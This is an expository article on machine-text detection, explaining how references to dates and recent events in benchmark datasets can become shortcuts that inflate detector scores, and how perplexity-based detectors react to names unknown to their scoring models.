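# Temporal cues in machine-text detection: how references to current events reveal the label, and why anonymising the text may not remove them

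## Detectors, training cutoffs and the details that date a text

Machine-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Universities run detectors on student essays, and publishers and online platforms have similar reasons to use them. Researchers build and test detectors on collections of texts of known origin. The human and machine texts in these collections often mention different dates, people and events, so a detector can come to rely on those details instead of on how people and machines write.

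*Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022), a survey of the field, defines its subject broadly as natural-language text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". This includes machine translations and summaries, as well as essays that a person began and a model finished. Most detection research uses a narrower definition. According to *DivScore* (2025), researchers typically treat detection as binary classification, in which each text is labelled either human or machine. A detector is any system that assigns these labels, and the generator is the language model that wrote a machine text.

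### Three kinds of detector

A supervised detector is a classifier trained on texts labelled as written by a person or by a model. Some developers first reduce each text to a list of measurable features. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, started with 38 features, including sentence count, vocabulary size and the rate of repeated word pairs, and kept the 30 most useful. Other developers take a pretrained language model, often RoBERTa or BERT, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on the labelled texts. They don't specify which properties of a text the model should use, so it adjusts to whatever separates the human texts from the machine texts. Fine-tuned classifiers do exceptionally well when the test texts closely resemble the training texts, according to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*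 (2026). They can do worse when the subject area or the generator changes, as *MD-ProTector* (2026) points out.

Likelihood-based detectors are not trained on labelled examples. They use a language model to assign a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Machine-written text tends to contain more of the probable tokens than human writing does. GLTR, an early tool, looks at each token's rank in the model's list of likely continuations. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks how far its probability falls, because machine text tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability function. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are later methods of the same kind. The literature calls all of these "zero-shot", although they typically use some labelled data for calibration, as *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, observes. They also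 depend on the scoring model's training data, which may include little about recent events or specialised fields. *DivScore* points out that in medicine and law, human and machine texts may both be unfamiliar to the scoring model, and the statistical gap between them can collapse.

One can also ask a general language model whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and take its answer as the verdict. The prompt may include a few labelled examples or ask for reasons. This approach requires no training and no access to token probabilities, but it brings in whatever the model has learned about the world, including when events happened.

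Watermarking is a separate technique in which a generator's developer adds a hidden statistical signal to the output. It works only if the developer cooperates, and it does not depend on what a text mentions.

### How researchers score detectors

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels as machine-written. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

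A detector can have high accuracy and a high false-positive rate at the same time. In a collection with nine machine texts for every human one, a detector that labels everything as machine-written has an accuracy of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 100 percent. ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold between the two labels, so it is useful for comparing methods, but it is a poor guide to how many people a detector would wrongly accuse at the threshold in use. Wrong accusations are what matter most to a university. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports a false-positive rate below 1 percent for whole documents and below 4 percent for single sentences, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. At a rate of 1 percent, a million honest essays would still lead to 10,000 wrong accusations.

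### Shortcuts

Each of these scores describes performance on a particular collection of texts, and collections have quirks. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one collection but is not what the researchers meant to measure.

The classic example in language data comes from natural language inference, where a system must decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), rules it out or leaves it open. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. For two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set right, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3 percent.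 On MultiNLI it got 52 to 54 percent, against about 35. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to do this, because the label describes how the two sentences relate.

The habits of the crowd workers explain most of this. When they had to write a contradiction, many negated something. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradicting hypothesis was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were therefore signs of contradiction, and longer hypotheses were a sign of neutral. Gururangan and colleagues then retested three leading inference systems, which did receive the premise, on only the items the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best system fell from 86.5 percent on the full SNLI test to 72.7 percent on these items. That is still far above chance, so the system had clearly learned something about inference,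 but its score on the full test overstated how much.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same giveaway when language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" still top the list of words that signal a contradiction.

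The problem with SNLI is that certain words appear more often under some labels than others, although this doesn't make any single item wrong. A test set from the same source has the same skew, so an ordinary test score will not expose it. Pudasaini and colleagues apply this reasoning to detectors. They treat a detector as an instrument for measuring machine authorship, and argue that a high benchmark score establishes only that it separates the labels within one dataset. The detector could be relying on differences in topic, genre, length or how the researchers gathered the texts. It could also be relying on date, because of how developers train language models.

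### Training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish this date. OpenAI's documentation lists 30 April 2026 for *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's lists January 2026 for *Claude Fable 5*, which was released on 9 June 2026, more than four months after its cutoff. Anthropic has also committed not to retire the model before June 2027, when any text it writes without outside sources will be based on knowledge about sixteen months old.

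Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute each next token. These stay fixed once training ends, so the model cannot report later events. It can still write about the following year, but only by guessing, inventing, or using dates set in advance, such as holidays and scheduled elections.

Real information about events after a model's training cutoff has to come with the request, through a search tool, a document that the user supplies, or a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. For example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2026. It also describes a suspension of access to two other models in June 2026, and adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Such notices go to users of Anthropic's apps. According to Anthropic's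 *System prompts*, the updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other people's programs call the model. Researchers who generate thousands of texts for a benchmark usually work through this kind of interface, so the model has no news from after its cutoff unless they provide it.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured when different models' knowledge ends. They selected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 whose answers could not have been predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York City hotel on 4 December 2024. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. On later events, its scores dropped, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5 to 77.0 percent.

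Other models had less clear cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff listed by Pęzik and colleagues. After the drop, it declined only 32.2 percent of the questions and answered the rest, mostly badly. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early.

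In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define the effective cutoff of a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that a model's predictions fit best. To find it, they tested a set of open models on monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but their predictions best fitted versions from 2019. Large web crawls contain many old copies of the same pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. A published cutoff is therefore best read as the latest possible date, and the newest events that a generator writes about with any ease may be considerably older.

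### Details that date a text

A temporal marker is anything in a text that helps to date it. An explicit marker states a date, and an implicit marker names or describes something datable.

| Kind of marker | Example | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date | "on 14 March 2025" | A day, month and year |
| Relative date | "last Tuesday" | A day shortly before the time of writing, with no year |
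| Named person in office | "Prime Minister Rishi Sunak" | October 2022 to July 2024 |
| Named event | "the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank" | March 2023 or later |
| Described but unnamed event | "the container ship stuck across the Suez Canal" | March 2021 or later |
| Product or price | "the new iPhone 15, from $799" | Autumn 2023 or soon after |
| Vocabulary of a period | "self-isolating", "social distancing" | Probably 2020 or later |

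Developers of date-tagging software sort time expressions more finely. *TEMPS* (2026), a paper on searching text by time, separates absolute dates, expressions that depend on the moment of writing ("yesterday"), expressions that depend on a date earlier in the text, and durations. *Multilingual Normalization of Temporal Expressions with Masked Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a document from 1 May 2022, in which "yesterday" means 30 April 2022. Without the document's date, "yesterday" could be any day, just as "May" alone could belong to any year. For this reason, *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark of questions about time, counts such expressions as implicit.

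Stated dates can also be scarce and misleading. In TimeBank-Dense, a standard research corpus, only about 20 percent of event mentions connect to a time expression, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (2019) describes a document from 1999 whose mention of 1995 misled two older dating methods.

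If a text reports an event as past, the event sets only the earliest date the text could have been written. An essay on the French Revolution could come from any year since. An accurate account of an unforeseeable event in 2026 all but rules out a generator with a 2024 cutoff and no outside information, but the absence of recent events is much weaker evidence, because people often write about old or timeless subjects.

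Researchers also study how to estimate when a text was written from its content, which the survey *It's High Time* (2025) calls document dating. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) showed that software can do this from words alone, without any dates. In Wikipedia biographies, names gave the strongest evidence of the period a text was about. In Project Gutenberg fiction, which rarely mentions historical figures, the general vocabulary of a period indicated when the author wrote. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) describes how papyrologists do something similar by hand. Besides studying the handwriting, they search a text for a known person or an economic or social institution, and if they find no such clue, they settle for a rough date within a century or so. None of this work involved detectors, but it shows that the lower rows of the table carry information a machine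 can use.

### The problem

Suppose researchers collect news articles that journalists wrote in 2026 and have a model with a 2024 cutoff write articles on similar subjects. Officeholders, disasters and products that first made news in 2026 will appear almost only in the human-written articles. A detector that has learned to treat such details as a sign of a human author will score well on this collection, and its score will look like skill at recognising machine writing. On other texts, the same rule can lead it to label a person's article about the Middle Ages as machine-written, or a news article by a model with a search tool as human. An obvious remedy is to anonymise the texts by removing names, dates and other identifying details or replacing them with placeholders such as [PERSON] and [DATE]. But this can leave residual cues, such as an event described without being named, or a price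 or turn of phrase specific to one year. Measurement is needed to establish how far detectors rely on temporal markers and how much of that reliance survives anonymisation.

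## How the collection of texts links dates to authorship

Researchers building a collection of texts for a detector need texts that people certainly wrote and machine texts to compare them with, and how they obtain each kind can link dates to authorship. If the human texts are newer than the generator's training cutoff, recent details become a sign of a human author. If the human texts all predate ChatGPT, old details become the sign instead. A generator given only a title or topic tends to write in general terms, so specific details of any date suggest that a person wrote the text.

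### Human texts newer than the generator

Suppose again that journalists wrote the human articles in 2026 and that the generator's cutoff is in 2024. Suppose also that the result of an election in early 2026 appears in 30 percent of the human articles and, through lucky guesses, in 1 percent of the machine articles. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a mention of the result favours a human author:

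P(mention | human) / P(mention | machine) = 0.30 / 0.01 = 30

Multiplying the prior odds of a human author by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the mention. If half the articles are human, the odds rise from 1:1 to 30:1, a probability of 30/31, or about 97 percent. A detector could therefore classify the article as human without using anything about how it is written. Even if there were nine machine articles for every human one, the mention would raise the probability of a human author from 10 to 77 percent.

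The absence of any mention of the election is much weaker evidence. The result is missing from 70 percent of the human articles and 99 percent of the machine ones, a ratio of 0.71, so the probability that an article is human falls only from 50 percent to about 41 percent. A single event therefore helps identify only some of the human articles. But a year of news contains thousands of datable events, names and products, and a detector that has learned to treat all of them as signs of a human author can find such signs in far more of the collection.

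Suppose the researchers put the facts of the election into the generator's prompt, and 28 percent of the machine articles mention the result. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.30/0.28, or about 1.07, so a mention of the result raises the probability that an article is human-written from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. The election is then almost useless for telling human and machine articles apart, even though the generator is the same model.

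The same thing happens in ordinary use, when people paste notes or a news report into a prompt or use a chatbot with a search tool. If half of all machine articles were written this way and the other half from the model's memory alone, 14.5 percent of them would mention the election. The ratio would then be about 2, and an article that mentioned the election would have a 67 percent probability of being human-written. A detector that had learned the ratio of 30 from the original collection would still treat the mention as near-proof of a human author, and would misclassify many machine articles as human.

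Recent texts are also harder to use as human examples, because researchers can no longer be sure that people wrote them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general language models as detectors. Besides existing benchmarks, they used 1,000 news articles published after every tested model was released. They had no independent record of who wrote these articles, so they compared the models' verdicts with those of Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human. It flagged only one of the 9,687 English benchmark texts that the researchers trusted to be human. The higher rate on the news articles could mean that Carbon makes more mistakes on recent human writing, or that some of the 812 articles were machine-written and Pangram missed them.

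### Human texts older than ChatGPT

Using old texts avoids this uncertainty. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, reasoned that a social-media post from 1 January 2019 or earlier is very unlikely to be machine-written, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. A detector that flags such a post is almost certainly wrong. The comments in their results come from 2019, slightly after this cutoff but years before chatbots were widely available. The detector RADAR flagged 40 to 73 percent of the 2019 Reddit comments, depending on the forum, while the other three detectors in the Reddit test flagged 9 to 21 percent.

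Testing a detector only on old human-written posts is a sound way to measure its false positives on old posts. The test includes no machine text, so the detector can't gain an unfair advantage by separating old texts from new ones. The result may not carry over to recent posts, because a detector that treats old details as a sign of human writing will wrongly flag posts from 2019 less often than posts about this week's news.

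Training on old posts is riskier. Dutta and colleagues first mixed pre-2019 posts with paraphrases of the same posts by GPT-4o and Llama 3, so both classes referred to the same people and events. They then ran the detector on a large pool of old posts and added the most confident half of its false positives to the training data as human examples. They repeated this process, called anticontent sampling, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The added posts have no machine-written counterparts, so details from before 2019 become more common in the human class than in the machine class.

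The effect on RAIDAR, another of the detectors, is consistent with this concern. After anticontent sampling, the share of 2019 comments it flagged fell from 14.8 to 9.3 percent on Fox News videos and from 13.9 to 11.0 percent on CNN videos. For 2024 comments, the share fell by less than one percentage point on both channels. The difference between the two years was smaller for MSNBC videos, but in the same direction. However, if some of the 2024 comments were machine-written, a better detector should still flag them. RAIDAR also classifies a text by how much a language model changes it when rewriting it, so dates could affect the result only indirectly. Because the margins of error are wide as well, this is weak evidence that the detector learned anything about dates.

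Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused*, applied the same guarantee to a whole benchmark, AINA-KK, which tests detectors on Kazakh. All 3,811 human passages existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022:

| Source of human text | Evidence of its date |
|---|---|
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Latest revision on 30 April 2022 |
| News sites | Latest capture by a web archive on 29 November 2022 |
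| Student reports and essays online | Latest capture on 29 November 2022 |
| General web pages | From a collection of 2018 web crawls, with no date for each page |

Each date shows only that the passage existed by then, and the text may be much older. Much of Kazakh Wikipedia, for example, came from a state encyclopedia in 2011. An early date doesn't rule out machine translation either. In a random sample of 52 human passages, Ozaman, a native speaker, found five that read like machine translations.

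The machine passages came from much newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This could produce differences unrelated to writing style. For example, Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from March 2019 to September 2022, and Astana before and after. A news story from 2020 would normally use Nur-Sultan, while a model writing in 2026 would probably use Astana. The name Nur-Sultan could therefore suggest a human author. However, Ozaman counted digits and unusual characters rather than names, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

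### The same detail can point either way

A reference to an event in 2025 can therefore suggest a human author in one collection and a machine in another, depending on whether the human writers or the generator had more recent information.

| Detail in the text | Human texts from 2026, generator with a 2024 cutoff | Human texts from 2021, generator with a 2025 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable event from 2025 | Strong sign of a human author | Strong sign of a machine |
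| Nothing later than 2021 | Weak sign of a machine | Weak sign of a human author |

A detector that learned this cue from the first collection would do worse on the second than one that ignored dates, because every mention of 2025 would push it towards the wrong answer. Combining the two collections might cancel out the cue, but only if they were similar in other ways. If the first contained news and the second contained essays, a flexible classifier could learn that 2025 suggests a human author in news and a machine in essays.

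Both rules have some basis outside the benchmarks, but a detector usually gets only the text as input. That is not enough to determine whether a text about 1995 was written in 1995, or whether a report of a recent election came from a person or from a model with a search tool.

General language models may already treat old texts as human-written, without learning to do so from a particular collection. Desai and colleagues found that in 9.5 percent of its explanations for fully human texts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. However, changing all the years to 2026 altered few verdicts by the strongest models.

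### Generators that receive only a title

Human texts can contain more specific details than generated ones even when the generator's knowledge is equally recent. A journalist writing about a flood has the river's name, the number of evacuated homes and the date of the mayor's press conference. A model that receives only the headline has to invent such details or leave them out. If it mostly leaves them out, specific details become a sign of a human author, whatever year they refer to.

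For many of the AINA-KK prompts, the model had to write an encyclopedia entry, news story, school essay or report from the title or opening clause of a human passage. For others, it had to continue a passage from roughly the first 50 words. Ozaman found that 86 percent of the human test passages contained a digit, compared with 28 percent of the machine passages from the generators used in training.

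The likelihood ratio for a digit is therefore 0.86/0.28, or about 3.1, so at even prior odds a passage with a digit has about a 75 percent chance of being human. The absence of digits is even more informative. Only 14 percent of the human passages have no digits, compared with 72 percent of the machine passages, so at even prior odds a passage without digits has about a 16 percent chance of being human. Relying on this cue could be unfair to people who write about subjects that need few numbers. Ozaman's fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of human passages without digits and 0.6 percent of those with digits.

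Digits are only a rough measure of specific detail, since they appear in prices and measurements as well as dates. The gap may also have causes other than the prompts. Ozaman points out that the human passages are extracts from published pages, while the machine passages are complete short compositions, which could affect how many numbers they contain. When cleaning the data, Ozaman also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers with placeholders, which now occur only in the human passages.

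### Human and machine versions of the same story

Researchers can weaken all these links by giving the generator the facts from a human text and asking it to write its own version. (A later section discusses how well this works.) PAN, a workshop on text forensics, took this approach for its first "Voight-Kampff" detection task. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann et al., 2024) describes the main dataset, PAN AI News 2021.

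The researchers downloaded 1,359 articles about major US news stories of 2021. They chose that year because it predates GPT-3.5, so they could be reasonably certain that people wrote the articles. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each article in ten bullet points. It also extracted the dateline, an opening such as "May 28 (Reuters)", and the names and roles of any people quoted. Other models received this information and wrote articles in the role of a journalist at the same outlet. The prompt required them to start with the same dateline and quote the same people, but did not specify what those people had said.

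This gives both versions the same date, main events and leading figures, so a 2021 dateline no longer suggests a human author. But details left out of the ten bullet points appear only in the human article, unless the model reproduces them from its training data. The quotations also differ, because the model makes up its own. A model with a later training cutoff could also mention how a story from March 2021 turned out, which the original journalist could not have known.

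The human articles were generally longer, so the researchers cut them to about the length of the machine articles. News reports tend to put background and minor details near the end, so the cuts probably also removed some of the extra detail. The lengths still differed slightly. On the main test set, a baseline that compared only the lengths of the two articles had a ROC-AUC of 0.60, somewhat better than chance.

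Each test item paired a human article with a machine article, and the detector had to pick out the human one. In the main test set, both articles covered the same story. In a "cross-topic" variant, the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the stories no longer matched. Shuffling made the task only slightly harder, although combining it with German machine texts produced one of the most difficult variants.

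This test can't show that detectors are unaffected by what a text is about. Most of the detectors scored each article separately and then compared the two scores, so changing an article's partner did not change its score. Shuffling also left the dates balanced, because every human article still came from 2021 and every machine article was still based on a story from 2021. The cross-topic variant tests whether detectors need two versions of the same story. Testing whether they rely on dates would require human and machine articles with different dates.

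In another variant, the generator rewrote the full human article, which preserves more of the original detail than a summary does. These rewrites were harder to detect than the articles in the main test set. This could be because detectors had been benefiting from missing details, but it could equally be because a rewrite keeps more of the original wording.

ELOQUENT, a partner workshop, invited teams to generate texts from short summaries of human texts, with the aim of fooling the detectors. One entry used a system that retrieves documents before writing, so it could in principle have added facts missing from the summary. Its texts were slightly easier to detect than those of the organisers' GPT-3.5 baseline. Each entry contained only a couple of dozen texts, and the two systems used different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of retrieval.

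*LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina et al., 2025) uses a looser kind of pairing for a much larger collection of English and Russian texts. Every machine text has a human text on the same theme, so a detector can't simply learn to label texts by topic. The researchers also matched text lengths across the two classes and kept related human and machine texts together when splitting the collection into training and test sets.

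The collection reportedly matches texts by theme and length rather than by date, and two texts on the same theme can contain very different amounts of datable detail. The generators wrote new texts based on human ones, shortened texts, expanded them, or modified the results of these tasks. A summary of a news report will probably lose some of the names and dates, while an expanded version may keep them and add general or invented material. The link between specific detail and authorship may therefore vary between tasks within the same collection.

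### How the mix of sources can restore the link

Pairing texts within each source may not be enough to separate date from authorship if some sources contain a larger share of human texts than others, as in PAN's 2025 task. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that combined extracts from 19th-century English novels, two older collections of essays and the 2021 news articles. Fourteen models wrote the new machine texts from summaries. The essay summaries included instructions for imitating the author's style, while the nov
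 extracts were continued in the manner of the original author.

The training data contained almost equal numbers of human and machine texts for the novels, but four times as many machine texts as human ones for everything else:

| Training source | Human texts | Machine texts | Share human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th-century fiction | 7,300 | 7,397 | 50 percent |
| Essays and 2021 news | 1,801 | 7,209 | 20 percent |

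A detector that could recognise only whether a text was set in the 19th century would have some information about whether a human wrote it. A mention of horse-drawn carriages would raise the probability of a human author from 38 percent, the average for the training data, to 50 percent. A reference to the internet would lower it to 20 percent. Genre divides the texts in the same way, so a detector could learn the same pattern from the style of fiction without using any dates. Either way, the pattern comes from how many texts the organisers took from each source, and would remain even if every machine text matched the period of its human original.

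For a few machine texts in the test set, the researchers also gave the models less information. In one of several attempts to make detection harder, they asked models to write like a seven-year-old from the main topic alone, without the key points of the human essay. The style may make these texts harder to recognise, but their lack of specific detail may make them easier to recognise.

The organisers chose 22 human originals for the 2025 ELOQUENT texts, all of which had documented versions from before 2020 or came directly from their authors. They ranged from an English translation of the Book of Esther to a 2025 introduction to language models. Detectors mistook only that introduction and the 1992 Maastricht Treaty for machine writing. One is recent and the other is decades old, so these errors don't suggest a simple effect of date. Both texts are formal and explanatory, which may have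 mattered more.

The 2026 task focused on mixed and disguised authorship, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026). It had new test data but the same training data as the year before, according to the dataset's public record (PAN, 2025), so the human news articles available for training were still from 2021. On the validation data, a simple linear classifier that used weighted word counts had a ROC-AUC of 0.996, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026). Vocabulary alone therefore almost completely separates the two classes. Word counts include names and years as well as stock phrases common in model output, so we can't tell from the score which of these the classifier relied on.

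## Why likelihood-based detectors react to unfamiliar events

Likelihood-based detectors classify text as human when a language model predicts it poorly. Language models predict names and events from after their training cutoff poorly, so a text about recent news can look human even if a machine wrote it. These detectors can react to such details without training on labelled texts, whereas a word-count classifier has to learn from labelled texts that certain names and years go with human authors.

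### Perplexity

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all L tokens. Natural logarithms of probabilities are measured in nats. A probability of 0.37 is about −1 nat, and a probability of 1 in 22,000 is about −10. The lower the perplexity, the easier the text was to predict.

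The simplest likelihood-based detector labels a text as machine-written if its perplexity is below a threshold. Suppose a model wrote a 100-token news report, and the detector's scoring model gives the tokens an average of −2.0 nats. The perplexity is e^2.0, or 7.4. Now suppose that five of the tokens are names that hardly appeared in the scoring model's training data, at −10 nats each. The average becomes

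(95 × −2.0 + 5 × −10) / 100 = −2.4

and the perplexity rises to e^2.4, or 11.0. With a threshold of 9, the detector would label the first version as machine-written and the second as human, although they differ in only five tokens.

An example in *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on using such detectors with commercial models, happens to show how a model's predictions can go out of date. After the word "President", the probabilities are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". "Donald" therefore scores −2.2 nats and "Joe" scores −1.0, so an article about the current president receives a small penalty. The penalty would be much larger for someone who was unknown when the training data ended.

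Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Mind the Gap*. They trained pairs of language models on equal amounts of text and tested both on articles from 2018 and 2019. One model's training data stopped in September 2017, while the other's included articles from the test period that were not in the test set. On the larger of two news collections, the model with older data had a perplexity of 21.3 and the model with newer data 18.4, a difference of 16 percent. The difference was 6 percent on the other news collection and 8 percent on scientific abstracts. The gap between the models widened as the test articles got further from the cutoff, and it grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers. It also grew faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

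The researchers also picked out 287 words that were common in the test articles but rare or absent in the older training data, such as "Ardern" and "Novichok". These words had a perplexity of 110, compared with 22 for all words. The first time one of them appeared in an article, its perplexity was about 695. The second time, it was 76, provided that the first mention was still in the model's context, so the model could copy it.

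Five mentions of one new name therefore change a detector's score less than five different names do. If the first mention in the 100-token report scores −10 nats and the four repeats score −3 each, the perplexity is 8.3, still below the threshold of 9. A 16 percent difference in perplexity is also only about 0.15 nats per word, whereas the five different names lower the average log-likelihood by 0.4 nats per token. The effect on an ordinary article would probably be modest, and articles full of new names are the most likely to cross a threshold. Lazaridou and colleagues used models much smaller than today's, although the larger ones they tried went out of date in the same way.

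### Comparing a text with alternatives

Perplexity depends on subject and style as well as authorship, so later detectors compare a text with other texts that could have stood in its place. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, used a second model, T5, to produce about 100 slightly different versions of each passage. T5 replaced short spans of text until it had changed about 15 percent of the words. The score is

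ln p(passage) − average of ln p(rewritten passage)

Machine text tends to be more probable than its rewrites, which gives a clearly positive score. Human text tends towards zero. On news articles, this raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.83 for plain log-probability to 0.97. (The method also divides the score by the standard deviation across the rewrites, which helps a little.)

If a rewrite keeps an unfamiliar name, the name lowers the probability of both the original and the rewrite, so its effect largely cancels out. If T5 replaces it with a familiar name, the rewrite becomes more probable and the passage looks more human. T5 dates from 2019, so it is unlikely to put a recent name back by chance. With 15 percent of words changed, rewrites would replace an average of 0.75 names out of the five in the example. If each replacement scored −2 nats instead of −10, the rewrites would gain six nats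 on average, and the score before division would fall by six.

Fast-DetectGPT does not rewrite the passage. At each position, it compares the actual token with other tokens that a model might have chosen after the same preceding text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, define the score as

(ln p(passage) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability across the sampled alternatives. Machine texts typically score about 3 and human texts about 0. Averaged over five open generators, the ROC-AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for DetectGPT, and the method ran about 340 times faster.

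The 100-token report has a total log-probability of −200 nats. If the alternatives average −245 with a standard deviation of 15, the report's score is 3.0, typical of machine text. The five unfamiliar names lower the total to −240 and the score to 0.3, typical of human text. This assumes that the alternatives' average stays at −245, as it would if the model gave high probability to other names in those places. If the model instead spread its probability over many names, the average would fall too, and the unfamiliar names would change the score less.

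### How far Binoculars cancels the effect

Binoculars uses a pair of models to estimate how predictable a text ought to be. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, explain the need for this with the "capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector receives only the answer, and without the prompt, the odd combination of words gives it a high perplexity, so a detector that relied on perplexity alone would label it as human.

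The Binoculars score is

log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The numerator is the average negative log-probability, in nats, that one model assigns to the actual tokens. The denominator is the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, −Σ p₁(v) ln p₂(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It estimates the negative log-probability of a token chosen by a machine at the same position, so it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. Text that scores below 0.901 is classified as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73, so it was classified correctly despite its high perplexity.

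Whether this also corrects for a recent name depends on the two models' predictions at that point in the text. When a news report is about to name a local resident, both models spread their probability over many names, so cross-entropy is high and offsets much of the actual name's surprisal. After "Prime Minister", both may concentrate their probability on whoever held the office when their training data ended. Cross-entropy is then low and offsets little of the surprisal of a new prime minister's name.

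The table applies this to the 100-token report. It assumes an average cross-entropy of 2.5 nats in the original text, 7 nats at the name of an unknown resident and 1.5 nats at the name of a new officeholder.

| Version of the text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unfamiliar names | 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.80 | Machine |
| Five unknown residents | 2.4 | 2.73 | 0.88 | Machine |
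| Five new officeholders | 2.4 | 2.45 | 0.98 | Human |

Binoculars should therefore cope better with names that were never predictable than with facts that have changed. Hans and colleagues compared subjects, languages and prompting styles, not dates, but some of their results are relevant. Random sequences of tokens had a mean score of about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human text, so dividing by cross-perplexity does not fully correct for unpredictable text. In languages that are scarce in training data, Binoculars rarely flagged human texts but often labelled machine texts as human. Unfamiliar events should also push the score towards human. An unusual style mattered much less. When the generator wrote like a pirate, the share of machine texts that Binoculars missed rose by about one percentage point.

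Conversely, detectors can mistake very familiar human texts for machine text. The US Constitution, which appears many times in training data, scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the machine side of the threshold.

The relevant cutoff for all these scores is the scoring model's, not the generator's. Hans and colleagues suggest that Binoculars can detect text from many generators partly because the generators' web training data comes from similar periods. Binoculars' standard scoring models, two versions of Falcon-7B, date from 2023, so this explanation is weaker for generators with 2026 cutoffs.

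This also means that the bias always favours the human label, whereas a trained classifier can learn to treat recent details as a sign of either label. Suppose the human texts in a collection are from 2021 and the generator's training data covers 2025. A likelihood-based detector with a 2023 scoring model would tend to treat mentions of 2025 as signs of a human author, which would hurt its performance. If the human texts were from 2025 and the generator's cutoff were in 2023, the same tendency would improve its performance.

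### The link to membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted books, for example, or for test questions that a model should not have seen. Like likelihood-based detectors, many of them look for texts to which the model gives unusually high probabilities. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that the best possible score for both tasks is the same ratio:

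P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

P_M(x) is the probability of text x under the model, and P_Q(x) is its probability in human writing as a whole.

If a text x came from either the model or the human distribution, no score catches more machine texts at the same false-positive rate than the ratio of x's likelihoods under the two distributions. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

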